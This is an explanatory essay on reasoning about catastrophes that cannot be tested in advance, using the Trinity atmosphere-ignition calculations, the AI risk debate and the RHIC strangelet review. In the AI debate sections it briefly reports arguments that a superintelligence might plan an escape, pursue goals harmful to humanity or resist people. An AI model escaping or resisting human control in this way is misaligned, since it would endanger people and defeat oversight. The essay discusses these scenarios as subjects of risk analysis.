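# How to reason about unlikely catastrophes that cannot be tested in advance

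## Why some catastrophes cannot be learned about by trial

An untestable catastrophe is a severe, irreversible outcome whose probability nobody can measure by letting it happen and counting how often it does. People can learn about most risks through observation or experiment. Insurers know how often houses burn because houses burn every day, and engineers learn how a beam fails by loading beams until they break. Neither method works for some disasters that new technology might cause, such as a runaway reaction in a particle collider, the escape of an engineered organism or the loss of control over an advanced AI system. People still have to decide whether to go ahead, so they reason about such cases using methods from physics, statistics, economics and philosophy. Physicists on the American atomic bomb project faced this problem early, during the Second World War, when they asked whether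 a nuclear explosion could set the air on fire.

### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In 1942, at a small meeting in Berkeley, Edward Teller asked what an atomic explosion would do to the nitrogen in the air. Two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can form other nuclei and release energy. If that energy heated the nearby air enough to make more nuclei react, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical division at the Los Alamos laboratory, described the episode in a 1991 interview, and Horgan (2015) published the transcript in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to head Los Alamos, told his superior, Arthur Compton, about the concern. Bethe worked on the problem and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely". Compton and Oppenheimer were less sure and concluded that confirming this would take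 further experiments, according to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024).

The best-known written argument is LA-602, a secret Los Alamos report that Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller finished in August 1946. People now cite this report as the safety case for the first nuclear test, Trinity, which took place a year earlier, in July 1945. Bethe always maintained that calculations had settled the matter before the test.

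Nuclear burning can spread through air only if each newly heated region gains energy from reactions faster than it loses energy. To estimate the gains, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller assumed that every reaction released 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), the yield of the most energetic outcome. They had no measurements of how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they used the full geometric size of the nucleus as the target, which turned out to be an overestimate. For the losses, they counted the X-rays that electrons give off in very hot air, which carry energy away because air is transparent to them. The calculated losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. They called the ratio of the two the "safety factor".

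Konopinski, Marvin and Teller left two gaps in their analysis. The safety factor shrank as the temperature rose, though it became thin only at temperatures far above any a bomb could reach. The report's graph gives temperatures in MeV, and one MeV corresponds to more than ten billion degrees, whereas Bethe (1946) put the air or water around an exploding bomb at about one million degrees. They also conceded a "distant probability" that air might burn in some more complicated way than the one they had analysed. The physicist Adrian Kent (2000), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, draws attention to this passage and to their admission that such a complex argument, with so little experimental basis, called for more work.

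The mathematician Richard Hamming (1998) recalled that a colleague asked him to check some calculations, which turned out to concern the probability that the test bomb would ignite the atmosphere. The arithmetic seemed right, but he couldn't vouch for the formulas describing how oxygen and nitrogen nuclei react, because nobody could run experiments at the energies needed.

Bethe thought people with this worry had the direction of the extrapolation wrong. Nuclei around a bomb, he wrote in 1946, would have lower energies than those physicists normally used in the laboratory, and well-confirmed theory can be safely extrapolated to low energies. Even when he allowed for the strongest possible resonance, a sharp peak in the reaction rate at a particular energy, the result was many powers of ten short of a chain reaction. He also pointed to the stars. Their centres reach about 20 million degrees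 and contain the same elements, yet the reaction between hydrogen and carbon there would take several million years to use up the carbon. A star burns steadily because radiation takes so long to escape, whereas a bomb heats a small volume that loses its heat at once. Bethe counted the stars only as supplementary evidence, since astronomers' figures for stellar temperatures themselves came from theory.

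Later work supported him. In the early 1950s physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory used a purpose-built accelerator to measure the fusion of nitrogen nuclei and found it less likely than Teller and his co-workers had assumed. In 1975 the Livermore weapons laboratory re-examined the question with modern computers. *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975), a letter from the laboratory's director, reports the results. His staff simulated a 375-megaton explosion in air with unrealistically reactive nitrogen, and the burning stopped after adding less than 2.5% to the energy of the bomb. They also simulated an ocean with more than 100 times the real share of deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen that fuses most easily. That reaction also stopped, as did one in pure heavy water.

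### Three in a million

The number that people remember, approximately three in one million, comes from a 1959 article in *The American Weekly*, in which the novelist Pearl Buck described a conversation with Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the passage. Buck wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the calculated chance of vaporising the earth had been higher than that, but it was slightly lower and the project continued.

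Kent found nothing resembling an estimate of the probability in LA-602, nor any result from which a reader could derive one. In 2000 he asked Bethe, through an intermediary, where Compton's figure had come from. Bethe replied that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". Bethe had told Horgan that Compton never saw the calculations.

Compton may not have said it. Kent infers that he did because he never corrected Buck in print, but Compton died in 1962, so he had at most three years to do so. Philip Ball, in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, wonders how much of the interview took place, because many of the quotations match Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. Horgan, retelling the story, gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. Such an error is easy to make and hard to catch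 when no calculation supports the number.

By a statistical rule of thumb, if an event fails to occur in *n* independent trials, one can say with 95% confidence that its chance per trial is below about 3/*n*. To establish a bound of three in a million this way, the project would have needed a million harmless explosions before the first one. The University of Seville's *Sorcerer's Apprentices* repeats Hamming's recollection that no small-scale test was possible either, because the bomb material must reach critical mass, the least amount that sustains a chain reaction, or there is no explosion. Nor could anyone have learned from a failure, as an engineer can from a collapsed bridge, because nobody would have survived the atmosphere catching fire to revise the theory.

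### What the numbers mean

The probability of a one-off event is a subjective probability, a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly someone believes a claim, whether or not it is based on a frequency. One traditional way to measure it is to ask what bets the person would accept. Before the Trinity nuclear test, Enrico Fermi jokingly offered bets on whether the air would catch fire, but nobody who bet on fire could have collected their winnings.

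Estimates of the chance of ignition varied widely. In an interview for the oral-history archive Web of Stories, Teller said that later measurements and calculations had lowered the chance from "one in a million" to none at all, or one in many trillions. Time reported that Bethe told a Senate committee ignition seemed "extremely unlikely". Three decades later, in reply to an article that had revived Compton's figure, Bethe wrote that ignition was "simply impossible" and not a matter of probabilities.

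Odds show the difference between "extremely unlikely" and "impossible". The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 10% is odds of 1:9. Evidence multiplies the odds. If a measurement result is ten times as likely when the bomb is safe as when it is dangerous, it lowers the odds of danger from 1:9 to 1:90, a probability of about 1.1%. The same result would lower a probability of three in a million, or odds of roughly 1:333,000, to odds of about 1:3.3 million. Odds of zero stay at zero when multiplied, so no evidence can change the mind of someone who gives a claim a probability of exactly zero. Bethe's "impossible" makes better sense as a statement about what follows from known physics, leaving aside how sure anyone should be of the physics.

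Expected loss is the sum of all possible losses, each multiplied by its probability. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945. If the Trinity test had truly had a three-in-a-million chance of killing all of them, the expected loss would have been about 6,900 lives, not counting people who would have been born later. The test could not have killed exactly 6,900 people in this way, because either everyone would have died or no one would have. The figure is useful for comparing risks, and it shows that a chance that sounds negligible may not be when everyone could die.

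When multiplying a probability by what is at stake, it also matters whether the probability is an estimate or a bound. A risk estimate is a best judgement of the probability. A risk bound is a ceiling that evidence places on the probability, and the true value may be far lower, even zero. Kent insists on this distinction in his criticism of safety reviews for particle colliders. The bounds he discusses rest on the absence of something people would expect to have seen if the risk were larger than some value. Such evidence rules out the larger values but gives no information about where below the ceiling the true value lies. The million harmless explosions would have yielded such a bound, and multiplying it by 2.3 billion would give an expected loss of at most 6,900 lives, possibly none. Pessimists go wrong when they treat a bound as an estimate, and optimists go wrong when they call a bound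 low without multiplying it by what is at stake.

Buck's sentence contains both the limit above which Compton would have stopped and an estimate of the risk, which calculation supposedly showed to be "slightly less". Physics could not have supplied the limit, because it depended on how much risk Compton was prepared to accept.

### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty, a distinction people still invoke in these arguments. He used "risk" for chances that someone can measure, either by reasoning from symmetry, as with dice, or by counting similar cases. A champagne maker can't tell which bottles will burst, but he knows roughly how many will, and he treats the breakage as an ordinary cost. Knight used "uncertainty" for situations so unusual that there are no similar cases to count. A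 manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory forms an opinion, and may also judge how reliable it is, but he has no frequencies to base either judgment on.

The ignition of the atmosphere was a case of uncertainty by Knight's test, because nobody had exploded an atomic bomb before. Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) became the standard answer to Knight. It showed that anyone whose choices satisfy certain conditions of consistency acts as if they held definite probabilities, for one-off events as much as for dice. On this view, Knight's line separates well-supported probabilities from badly supported ones, and people need to put a number on both. This reply is fair but incomplete, because someone who puts the probability of a catastrophe at three in a million and someone who puts it at one in many trillions can both be perfectly consistent, and Savage's conditions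 give no reason to prefer either estimate.

The later concept of deep uncertainty includes this disagreement in its definition. In a 2003 study for the RAND Corporation, Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes applied the term to situations in which the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. Knight's manufacturer is a single person who lacks data, whereas deep uncertainty may involve several people who have different models and would weigh the outcomes differently even if they shared one. Compton reportedly told Buck that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind, but someone who accepted the same physics and the same probability could reject that ranking.

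The ignition question was probably never deeply uncertain to those who had worked through it, because they shared a well-tested theory that strongly favoured one answer. Many of the catastrophes people now argue about are harder to assess because they have no equivalent of the energy budget. Where no agreed model exists, a single probability can hide most of the disagreement.

### Why a test may be out of reach

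People call a catastrophe untestable for several different reasons, and the reason affects what can stand in for the test.

Some catastrophes cannot be safely tested for because the test itself could cause them. If a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, the Trinity test could have been fatal, so physicists could not use it to find out beforehand whether it was safe. They could, however, test parts of the calculation separately. The measurements at Oak Ridge replaced its most doubtful input, and they put no one in danger because a reaction caused by a beam of nitrogen nuclei in an accelerator has nothing to spread to. But testing the parts does not check whether they have been put together correctly, so these measurements could not rule out the "less simple" mode of burning that LA-602 left open.

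In other cases the technology does not exist yet. A safety argument applies to a specific design, and before there is one, people are arguing about a class of things that somebody might build. An optimist and a pessimist can each have a different member of that class in mind without noticing. In 1946 Bethe declared the bombs of the day safe "by enormous margins" and saw good reasons to think that any conceivable improvement would be safe too, but he still held that each improved bomb would need its own detailed study before anyone tested it.

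A third obstacle is that a safe trial may be too small to resemble the full case. An experimenter can learn almost nothing about nitrogen burning from a chemical explosion or a lump of uranium below critical mass, because the process doesn't begin until some threshold is passed. Size can matter even without a sharp threshold. Bethe's explanation of why stars burn and air doesn't depends on volume. If a large enough body of water were heated all at once, the radiation could no longer escape quickly. He judged that this would take bombs many powers of ten larger than anyone had contemplated, so it didn't undermine his conclusion. But because volume matters, extrapolating from a successful small trial to a larger one requires a separate theory.

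Even experts get extrapolations of that kind wrong. On March 1, 1954, the United States exploded Castle Bravo, its first test of a deliverable hydrogen bomb, at Bikini Atoll. The designers expected six megatons. The bomb yielded 15, according to a caption in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*' republication of Bethe's 1950 article on the hydrogen bomb. Bravo had nothing to do with igniting the air, but an error of a factor of two and a half would be enough to exceed a thin safety margin, though not one of many powers of ten.

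### Two separate tasks

Compton's reported rule combines two tasks that call for different skills. The first is to estimate a probability, or at least an upper limit on it, without an observed frequency to work from. Physicists, statisticians and forecasters can help with this, and evidence can show them to be wrong. The second is to decide what to do with the result, including when the probability is tiny, when experts dispute it, or when nobody can supply one and the decision has to follow rules that don't require it. Kent complained that scientists had hardly examined the second task. He could find no serious attempt to say how improbable a catastrophe has to be before an experiment may go ahead. Two people can agree that the probability is three in a million and still disagree about whether to proceed, and further measurements of nitrogen would not settle their disagreement.

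## What confident optimists and cautious pessimists argue

People who argue publicly about untestable catastrophes often fail to separate how probable a disaster is from whether the risk is acceptable. An optimist who says a new technology will be fine may mean that disaster is very improbable, or that the benefits are worth the risk. A pessimist who wants to stop the technology may think disaster is probable, or improbable but still an unacceptable risk. Some pessimists claim only that nobody can rule out a disaster, while others are nearly sure one is coming. The debate over artificial intelligence (AI) has produced an unusually full written record of all these positions.

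### The case for going ahead

Optimists point out that people have predicted ruin from many inventions that went on to make life better. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (The Free Press, 2023), the economist Tyler Cowen gives the printing press as his example. He grants that the press contributed to Europe's wars of religion and later spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler, but thinks anyone replaying history would still choose to have it. Nobody in Gutenberg's time foresaw the harm or the good, so a society that insisted on a reliable forecast first would have gone without printing.

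Optimists also argue that societies adapt. Engineers and lawmakers rarely solve a technology's problems in advance, and instead repair faults as they appear, when they can see what went wrong. Cowen has helped to fund AI safety research, but he doubts that people can do much more for safety until they see more of the technology. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in the industry, is more confident. In *AI Will Save the World* (2023) he describes AI as something people own and control "like any other technology", and he dismisses the idea that it will decide to kill anyone as a film plot. Optimists add that delaying a technology also delays the cures it could bring and the protection it could give against other dangers.

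Finally, they question the quality of the warnings. Cowen mocks the "nine-part argument based upon eight new conceptual categories" because each added part could be wrong. He also argues that destruction is easier to describe than how millions of people will adjust to something new, so someone who imagines the future from scratch will grow gloomier the longer they go on. If he is right, thoughtful people would talk themselves into pessimism even if there were no danger, so the fact that many are pessimists is weaker evidence of danger than it looks.

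### The case for caution

Pessimists reply that people can learn only from mistakes they survive. If a technology's first serious failure kills everyone, it won't matter how many earlier inventions people fixed in time. Small failures may not come before large ones. Past successes are a good guide only if the new technology resembles the old ones in the ways that made them manageable.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute are much more confident than that. *AI #6*, an April 2023 issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, lists both as putting the risk of catastrophe from AI above 90%. They deny that this reflects general pessimism. In *Are you just pessimistic?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say they are more hopeful than the average person about nuclear power, genetic engineering and biotechnology, and probably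 less worried about nuclear war. They make an exception for superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than any human, because no other technology can think for itself, plan an escape or build something more powerful than itself. They argue that researchers are trying to build it and will probably succeed at some point, that current methods give people very little say over what it would pursue, and that most of the things it might pursue would be bad for humanity.

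The case for caution doesn't require a probability as high as Yudkowsky and Soares's. They themselves write that a fifty-fifty chance would be far more than enough to justify an aggressive international response. Refuting their confidence therefore isn't enough to show that it is safe to go ahead.

### The safe uncertainty fallacy

In a March 2023 essay, Cowen recommended "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario is unlikely. He called extinction through AI a distant possibility, like every other imaginable future. He also argued that decades of American dominance and slow technological change were ending whatever anyone did about AI, so holding back on AI would not preserve a safe status quo. And he feared that if Americans waited, China would build the technology instead.

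The blogger Scott Alexander answered in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on Astral Codex Ten. He described the fallacy as concluding that "it will be fine" because "we have no idea what will happen". He asked readers to imagine astronomers spotting an alien starship 100 miles long on its way to Earth. No one would know what it would do, but it would be unreasonable to conclude from this that it was harmless.

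Alexander then considered better arguments that Cowen might have had in mind. One was that things rarely threaten to wipe out humanity. None of the hundred or so major inventions since the beginning of farming has done so, which suggests a risk near zero. But Alexander could answer with a different reference class, the dozen or so occasions on which a more intelligent human species replaced a less intelligent one, which suggests a risk near 100%. That comparison is shaky, because a species that evolves into its successor has not been exterminated by it. Still, anyone who argues from a reference class has to defend choosing it. Alexander also considered whether Cowen was treating an unproven danger as no danger. Some doctors did that early in the Covid pandemic, when they reassured people that there was "no evidence" of the virus spreading between humans, although nobody had yet studied whether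 it did.

Cowen called this a "gross misrepresentation" in a reply that *AI #6* quotes. He complained that Alexander had ignored China, Knightian uncertainty, the point that AI was coming anyway, and the need to see more progress before anyone could improve safety. Alexander responded with an analogy to climate change, saying that China's coal plants make it harder to limit warming but don't make warming harmless.

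Much of this dispute comes from the difference between estimating the probability of disaster and deciding what to do about it. Cowen's point about China and the end of the old stability is relevant only to the decision. If the technology will arrive whatever one country decides, that country may not be justified in stopping, even if the probability of disaster is high. But Cowen also made a claim about probability when he called all the possibilities distant, and Alexander's criticism of that claim succeeds. A specific scenario is usually improbable, but extinction could happen in many different scenarios. If 30 of 100 equally likely futures end in extinction, each future has only a 1% chance, but the chance of extinction is 30%.

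People can sometimes predict the short run even when they can't predict the long run. A reader commenting on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk* observed that engineers can tell that a particular reactor design might melt down even if they don't know what nuclear power will eventually do to society.

### Why ignorance gives no number

Alexander suggested that a person who is totally uncertain whether a statement is true should give it a 50% probability. His example was "bloxors are greeblic", which contains two words he had made up. This is a case of what philosophers call the principle of indifference, that people should treat possibilities as equally probable when they have no reason to favour any of them. With ten such possibilities, each would get 10%.

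Someone who knows nothing about a subject also doesn't know how to divide up the possibilities. Suppose every bloxor is exactly one of greeblic, plimmic or tovic. A person who is asked about each type separately and answers 50% every time has given probabilities that add up to 150%, which is impossible. Dividing evenly among the three gives 33% each, but someone else could split "plimmic" into two varieties and get 25% each. These estimates differ only because the two people sorted bloxors differently, and neither knows anything else about them.

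The starship example works the same way. Sorting the outcomes into "kills us" and "doesn't" gives a 50% chance of disaster. Alexander drew up a longer list, on which the aliens might be scientists, missionaries, traders in need of uranium or long dead, and killing all humans was a single entry. With 100 entries the danger falls to 1%, and doubling the list would halve it again. A pessimist can instead add lethal entries, such as aliens who kill for resources, by accident, through disease or out of religious duty. Nine lethal entries and one harmless one give 90%. Alexander objects that people who use such lists wrongly assume the entries are equally specific and equally likely. This objection applies equally to the pessimist's list, so inferring from "we cannot know" that disaster is likely is the same fallacy as inferring that it is unlikely.

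Yudkowsky and Soares also reject this kind of counting. They imagine someone predicting that in 200 years there will be exactly eight whales, all of them purple. People could write as many stories in which this happens as stories in which it doesn't, but that wouldn't make the two outcomes equally likely. They argue that such a narrow outcome won't occur unless something powerful is aiming for it, and they think a good future with superintelligence is similarly narrow.

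Their comparison holds only if people can't aim for the outcome they want. Most arrangements of an airliner's parts can't fly, but airliners fly because engineers don't assemble them at random. The argument therefore depends on their claim that current methods give people very little control over what an AI pursues. An optimist can also dispute how narrow the target is, since many quite different futures might be tolerable. Evidence can help with both questions. Replying only that the future is hard to predict doesn't answer the argument, because whether surprises are welcome depends on how things go by default. Unknown factors are a small worry for a bridge of proven design, but they are no reason to expect new code to work on its first run, when it usually crashes.

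### How much evidence a middling estimate needs

When three people put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 10% and 90%, the middle estimate is far from both of the others in odds, even though it sounds modest.

| Change in probability | Change in odds | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 10% | 1:999 to 1:9 | 111 |
| 10% to 90% | 1:9 to 9:1 | 81 |
| 0.1% to 33% | 1:999 to 1:2 | about 500 |

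Someone who starts at 0.1% and ends at 10% has accepted evidence strong enough to multiply the odds by 111. Going from 10% to 90% takes less evidence, enough to multiply the odds by 81. Seven observations, each twice as likely if the danger is real, would multiply the odds by 128 and raise 0.1% to about 11%, and six more would raise it to about 89%. Someone at 10% who calls 90% absurdly overconfident should be able to say which evidence raised their estimate from 0.1%, and why similar evidence could not exist for raising it to 90%.

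The same arithmetic works against the confident pessimist, who needs a second batch of evidence beyond the good reasons for 10%. The observations must also be independent. If all seven depend on a single assumption about how AI systems form goals, together they may provide little more evidence than one, which would only double the probability from 0.1% to 0.2%.

The starting figure matters as much as the evidence, so two people who agree on every piece of evidence can still disagree widely if they began with different reference classes. A person who starts at 10% can hold that estimate without any evidence. Alexander's own estimate of 33% means something different depending on whether he started from the record of inventions or from the record of extinct human species.

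### Past false alarms

Many optimists use past alarms as their reference class. Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023) compares Yudkowsky with the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who warned that overpopulation would bring "the end" within 15 years. In *The doomers were right*, Algon33 recalls that the AI researcher Yann LeCun likened fears of AI to old fears about coffee. Cold Button Issues' *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* cites Ryan Briggs's broader observation that people have often predicted the end of the world, sometimes at the hands of gods, and have always been wrong.

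One failed prediction shows only that such warnings can be wrong, which nobody denies. Alexander made this complaint about the coffee comparison on Astral Codex Ten, though he allowed that people who mention coffee may mean to point to a long list of similar panics. A long list is stronger evidence if it was compiled fairly, but a list of only failed warnings can't show how often warnings fail. It also matters what people did after each warning. Before the year 2000, companies and governments spent heavily on correcting programs that stored years as two digits, and little went wrong. People disagree about whether the warning was a false alarm or the corrections prevented a disaster.

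An alarm can be good even if a fair record shows that most of its warnings were false. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse argues that the body overreacts to possible threats because being killed once is far worse than a hundred needless scares. Thingfinder's *In matters of life and death* (2025) repeats this comparison. If ignoring a real snake is exactly 100 times as bad as running from a stick, it makes sense to run whenever the chance of a snake exceeds 1%. Of the alarms that only just pass this threshold, 99 in 100 will be false.

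Dismissing every warning looks like an excellent policy until a real threat arrives. Zvi's *Rock is Strong* discusses a security guard who finds that every noise outside his shop is the wind. If he hears one noise a night and thieves come once in 15 years, a guard who always blames the wind is right 99.98% of the time but misses every robbery.

These examples favor pessimists, because running from a stick takes almost no effort. Stopping a technology may mean giving up a great deal, and there will be more than one warning to act on. Yudkowsky himself gave optimists a good example in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (2006). Engineers had warning signs about the rubber seals that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, but he pointed out that, without hindsight, managers could have prevented the accident only by acting on every warning that looked equally severe.

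In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander describes a doctor who warns a patient that an experimental drug may be unsafe at 100 mg, then at 250 mg, then at 500 mg. The patient survives each dose, laughs at the doctor and dies at 1,000 mg. The doctor had said only that each dose might be dangerous, so the patient's survival at the lower doses did not prove him wrong. Alexander thought critics of a California AI safety bill made the same mistake as the patient when they argued that earlier, smaller models had turned out to be harmless.

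How much credibility a warner should lose when nothing happens depends on the probability they gave. Alexander imagines two equally credible theories, one on which each shipment of a new weapon to Ukraine carries a 2% chance of a Russian nuclear strike, and one on which it carries none. After three shipments without a strike, the probability of the first theory falls only from 50% to 48.5%, because even if it is true, the chance of no strike in three shipments is about 94% (0.98³). It would take about 34 shipments without a strike to halve the theory's odds, and about 114 to divide them by ten. A warner who had claimed a 90% chance each time would lose almost all credibility after three, because the chance of no strike would have been only one in a thousand if the claim were true.

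HumanProgress quotes Stewart Brand, a former supporter of Ehrlich, who asked how many years the world has to go on before a prophet of doom admits that his reason for predicting its end was wrong. The answer was 15 years for Ehrlich, but it is decades for someone who claims a 2% chance of catastrophe per year. Yudkowsky's claim is about what follows if someone builds a superhuman AI, so the years before then don't test it. Such a claim is legitimate, but it also protects him from the usual penalty for being wrong. Critics can fairly ask what he expects to see before such an AI is built.

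The blog post *AI risks* (2023), on Further or Alternatively, argues more carefully from a safe record. It describes an imaginary graph of how clever computers had become against how much they resisted people. The line was flat as of March 2023, even though computers had by then far outdone hippos at human-like tasks. If resistance came with cleverness, the post argues, some of it should already have appeared. This is real evidence against the theory that resistance grows gradually with cleverness, but only as long as the line stays flat. It is much weaker evidence against a theory in which the trouble begins above some threshold, as the drug's toxicity did.

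### Who has to prove what

Each side assigns the burden of proof to the other because whoever carries it tends to lose. Nobody can prove that an untestable catastrophe won't happen, or demonstrate one without causing it. A reader on Astral Codex Ten called this "null hypothesis football", in which one team assumes zero risk until someone proves danger and the other assumes danger until someone proves safety.

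In April 2023 Cowen asked on Marginal Revolution for a refereed paper in a leading journal with a formal model showing that the risk from advanced AI was fairly high, and he found none. He argued that if the risk were even 30%, somebody should be able to model the basic mechanism, though he granted that the lack of such a paper did not make the claims wrong. Richard Ngo, who then worked on governance at OpenAI, agreed that researchers had made too little effort to write formal papers, and he knew of only one that had passed peer review. But he doubted that a formal model would help much. He thought that once people find the danger credible, they should make investigating it a priority, whether they put the risk at 10% or 90%.

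Ngo's reply works for research, which costs little money, but is less persuasive for bans. In an EconTalk interview (May 2023), Cowen complained that people worried about AI were too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state over a risk that was far from certain. Yglesias (2026) reports in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.* that Cowen has more recently asked them for predictions that investors could use. Yglesias answered that the investment advice he had received from such people was mostly to buy, and that their tip to buy Nvidia had paid off. As with Fermi's bets, nobody could collect on a bet on extinction, so markets can test only what pessimists expect to happen before then.

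A burden of proof is a rule for how to act while a question is open, not evidence about the answer. Criminal courts acquit when there is reasonable doubt about guilt because most people think jailing an innocent person is worse than freeing a guilty one. An acquittal doesn't mean the jurors thought the defendant was probably innocent. Similarly, pessimists place the burden on developers because extinction can't be undone, and optimists place it on critics because anyone can invent a danger that nobody can disprove.

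The burden of proof can also shift during an argument. Teller named a specific reaction by which a bomb might ignite the air, and the physicists who had the knowledge to check it then had to do so, even though he had not proved it would happen. Under this arrangement, developers don't have to answer every vague fear, and critics don't have to prove a disaster using information that only the developers hold. It leaves open how strong the developers' answer has to be.

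### Biases in both directions

Each side can also cite psychological research suggesting that the other side's judgement is distorted. Availability bias is the tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Yudkowsky cites studies of people living on flood plains, who treated the worst flood they remembered as the worst that could happen. When dams stopped the small floods, people felt safe and took fewer precautions, and average yearly damage rose even though floods came less often. Nobody remembers a human extinction, so Yudkowsky expects people to underrate the risk of one. But the same bias can also make people overestimate a risk. In other research he cites, people greatly overestimated rare causes of death, and their errors closely followed what newspapers chose to report. Films about murderous robots could have a similar effect.

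Added detail can also mislead people into thinking a scenario is more likely. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a fictional woman named Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about discrimination. Of 88 students, 89% ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller". It can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy, and professional forecasters make it too. One group of analysts estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and such a break, and gave significantly higher figures.

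Optimists can use this result against any vivid, step-by-step story of how a technology kills everyone. But it applies equally to detailed reassurances. Yudkowsky's example is a promise that a United Nations commission will develop a dangerous technology first, keep it from spreading, and hold it back until there is a complete defence that will last indefinitely. Each added detail makes the promise sound more solid, but is also one more thing that could go wrong.

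People also tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several things will happen. With seven independent dangers of 10% each, the chance that at least one occurs is about 52%. The same reasoning applies to the chance of human extinction from any cause and the chance that at least one of several safeguards will work. Pessimists tend to list the dangers and optimists the safeguards, and either group can reach the wrong answer if the items on its list are not independent.

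## What can be inferred from a disaster not having happened

The fact that a feared disaster has never happened is evidence that it is unlikely. We can calculate the strength of that evidence with a few lines of algebra, as long as the past occasions were fair trials of the danger. Deciding what counts as a fair trial is harder, and it took up much of the argument when physicists tried in 1999 to show that a new particle collider would not destroy the Earth.

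### The arithmetic of a clean record

Suppose the trials are independent and each has the same chance of disaster, *p*. The chance of getting through *n* trials without a disaster is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which shrinks as *p* grows. Statisticians usually set the upper limit on *p* at the value that would give a clean record only a 5% chance, which they find by solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −2.996. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so the limit is about 3/*n*. This is the rule of thumb from the Trinity example, known as the rule of three. For 99.9% confidence instead of 95%, the 3 becomes 6.9.

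Showing with 95% confidence that the risk of disaster is below one in a million per trial takes about three million trials without one, or more than 8,000 years at one trial a day. The 95% means that if the true risk were higher than one in a million, three million trials would pass without a disaster less than 5% of the time. The chance that the true risk is below one in a million isn't necessarily 95%, because it also depends on how probable a higher risk was before the trials began.

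In the eighteenth century, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a way to estimate the risk from the same kind of record, rather than only put a ceiling on it. His rule of succession puts the chance of disaster on the next trial at 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* trials without one. The rule can be derived by treating the unknown risk as the distance, in metres, from the left end of a one-metre line to a marker that lands on it at random. Each trial is a ball that also lands on the line at random, and a ball to the left of the marker is a disaster. After *n* balls without a disaster, the marker is the leftmost of *n* + 1 objects. The next ball is equally likely to take any of *n* + 2 places in the order, and only one is to the left of the marker.

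After 1,000 trials without a disaster, the rule of three gives a ceiling of 0.3% on the risk per trial, and Laplace's rule gives an estimate of about 0.1%. With no trials at all, Laplace's rule gives 50%, the same figure that Alexander gave for bloxors, and for a similar reason. Dropping the marker at random treats every risk between 0 and 1 as equally likely beforehand and leaves out the possibility that the disaster can't happen. Suppose a physicist thinks there is an even chance that it can't, and otherwise reasons as Laplace did. After 1,000 trials without a disaster, she should put the chance of disaster on the next one at about one in a million, a thousand times lower than Laplace's figure.

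Both rules work only if the next trial resembles the earlier ones and the trials are independent. The patient in Alexander's story had survived three doses of the drug, but they didn't test the larger dose that killed him. About eighty years have passed since anyone used a nuclear weapon in war, and if each year were an independent trial, the ceiling would be just under 4% a year. But leaders, treaties and warning systems carry over from one year to the next, and a year with a crisis is far more dangerous than a quiet one.

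### The killer strangelet

Brookhaven National Laboratory planned to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in 1999. The machine would fire two beams of gold nuclei at each other, producing about 200 billion collisions over ten years. In July 1999 the physicist Frank Wilczek, replying to a worried reader in *Scientific American*, mentioned hypothetical particles called strangelets and compared them to "ice-9", a fictional substance that freezes an ocean on contact. After newspapers took up the story, Brookhaven's director asked a committee that included Wilczek to review the possible disasters. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, presents the committee's revised findings.

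Ordinary nuclei are made of up and down quarks. Strange matter would also contain strange quarks, and a strangelet is a small lump of it. For a strangelet to threaten the Earth, strange matter would have to be stable in bulk without outside pressure. Lumps small enough to come out of a collision would also have to last at least a ten-millionth of a second, about the time one needs to come to rest in the surrounding material. RHIC's collisions would have to be able to make such lumps, and the lumps would have to carry a negative charge.

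The charge matters because nuclei are positive. A negative strangelet would attract and absorb a nearby nucleus, which would make it positive. It would then capture electrons until it was negative again and absorb another nucleus. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) calculated in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* that at about 0.3 billionths of a gram the strangelet would be heavy enough to sink to the centre of the Earth, and that it might go on growing until the whole planet had become a ball about 100 metres in radius. A positive strangelet would instead gather a cloud of electrons and sit in the wall of the collider like an unusual atom.

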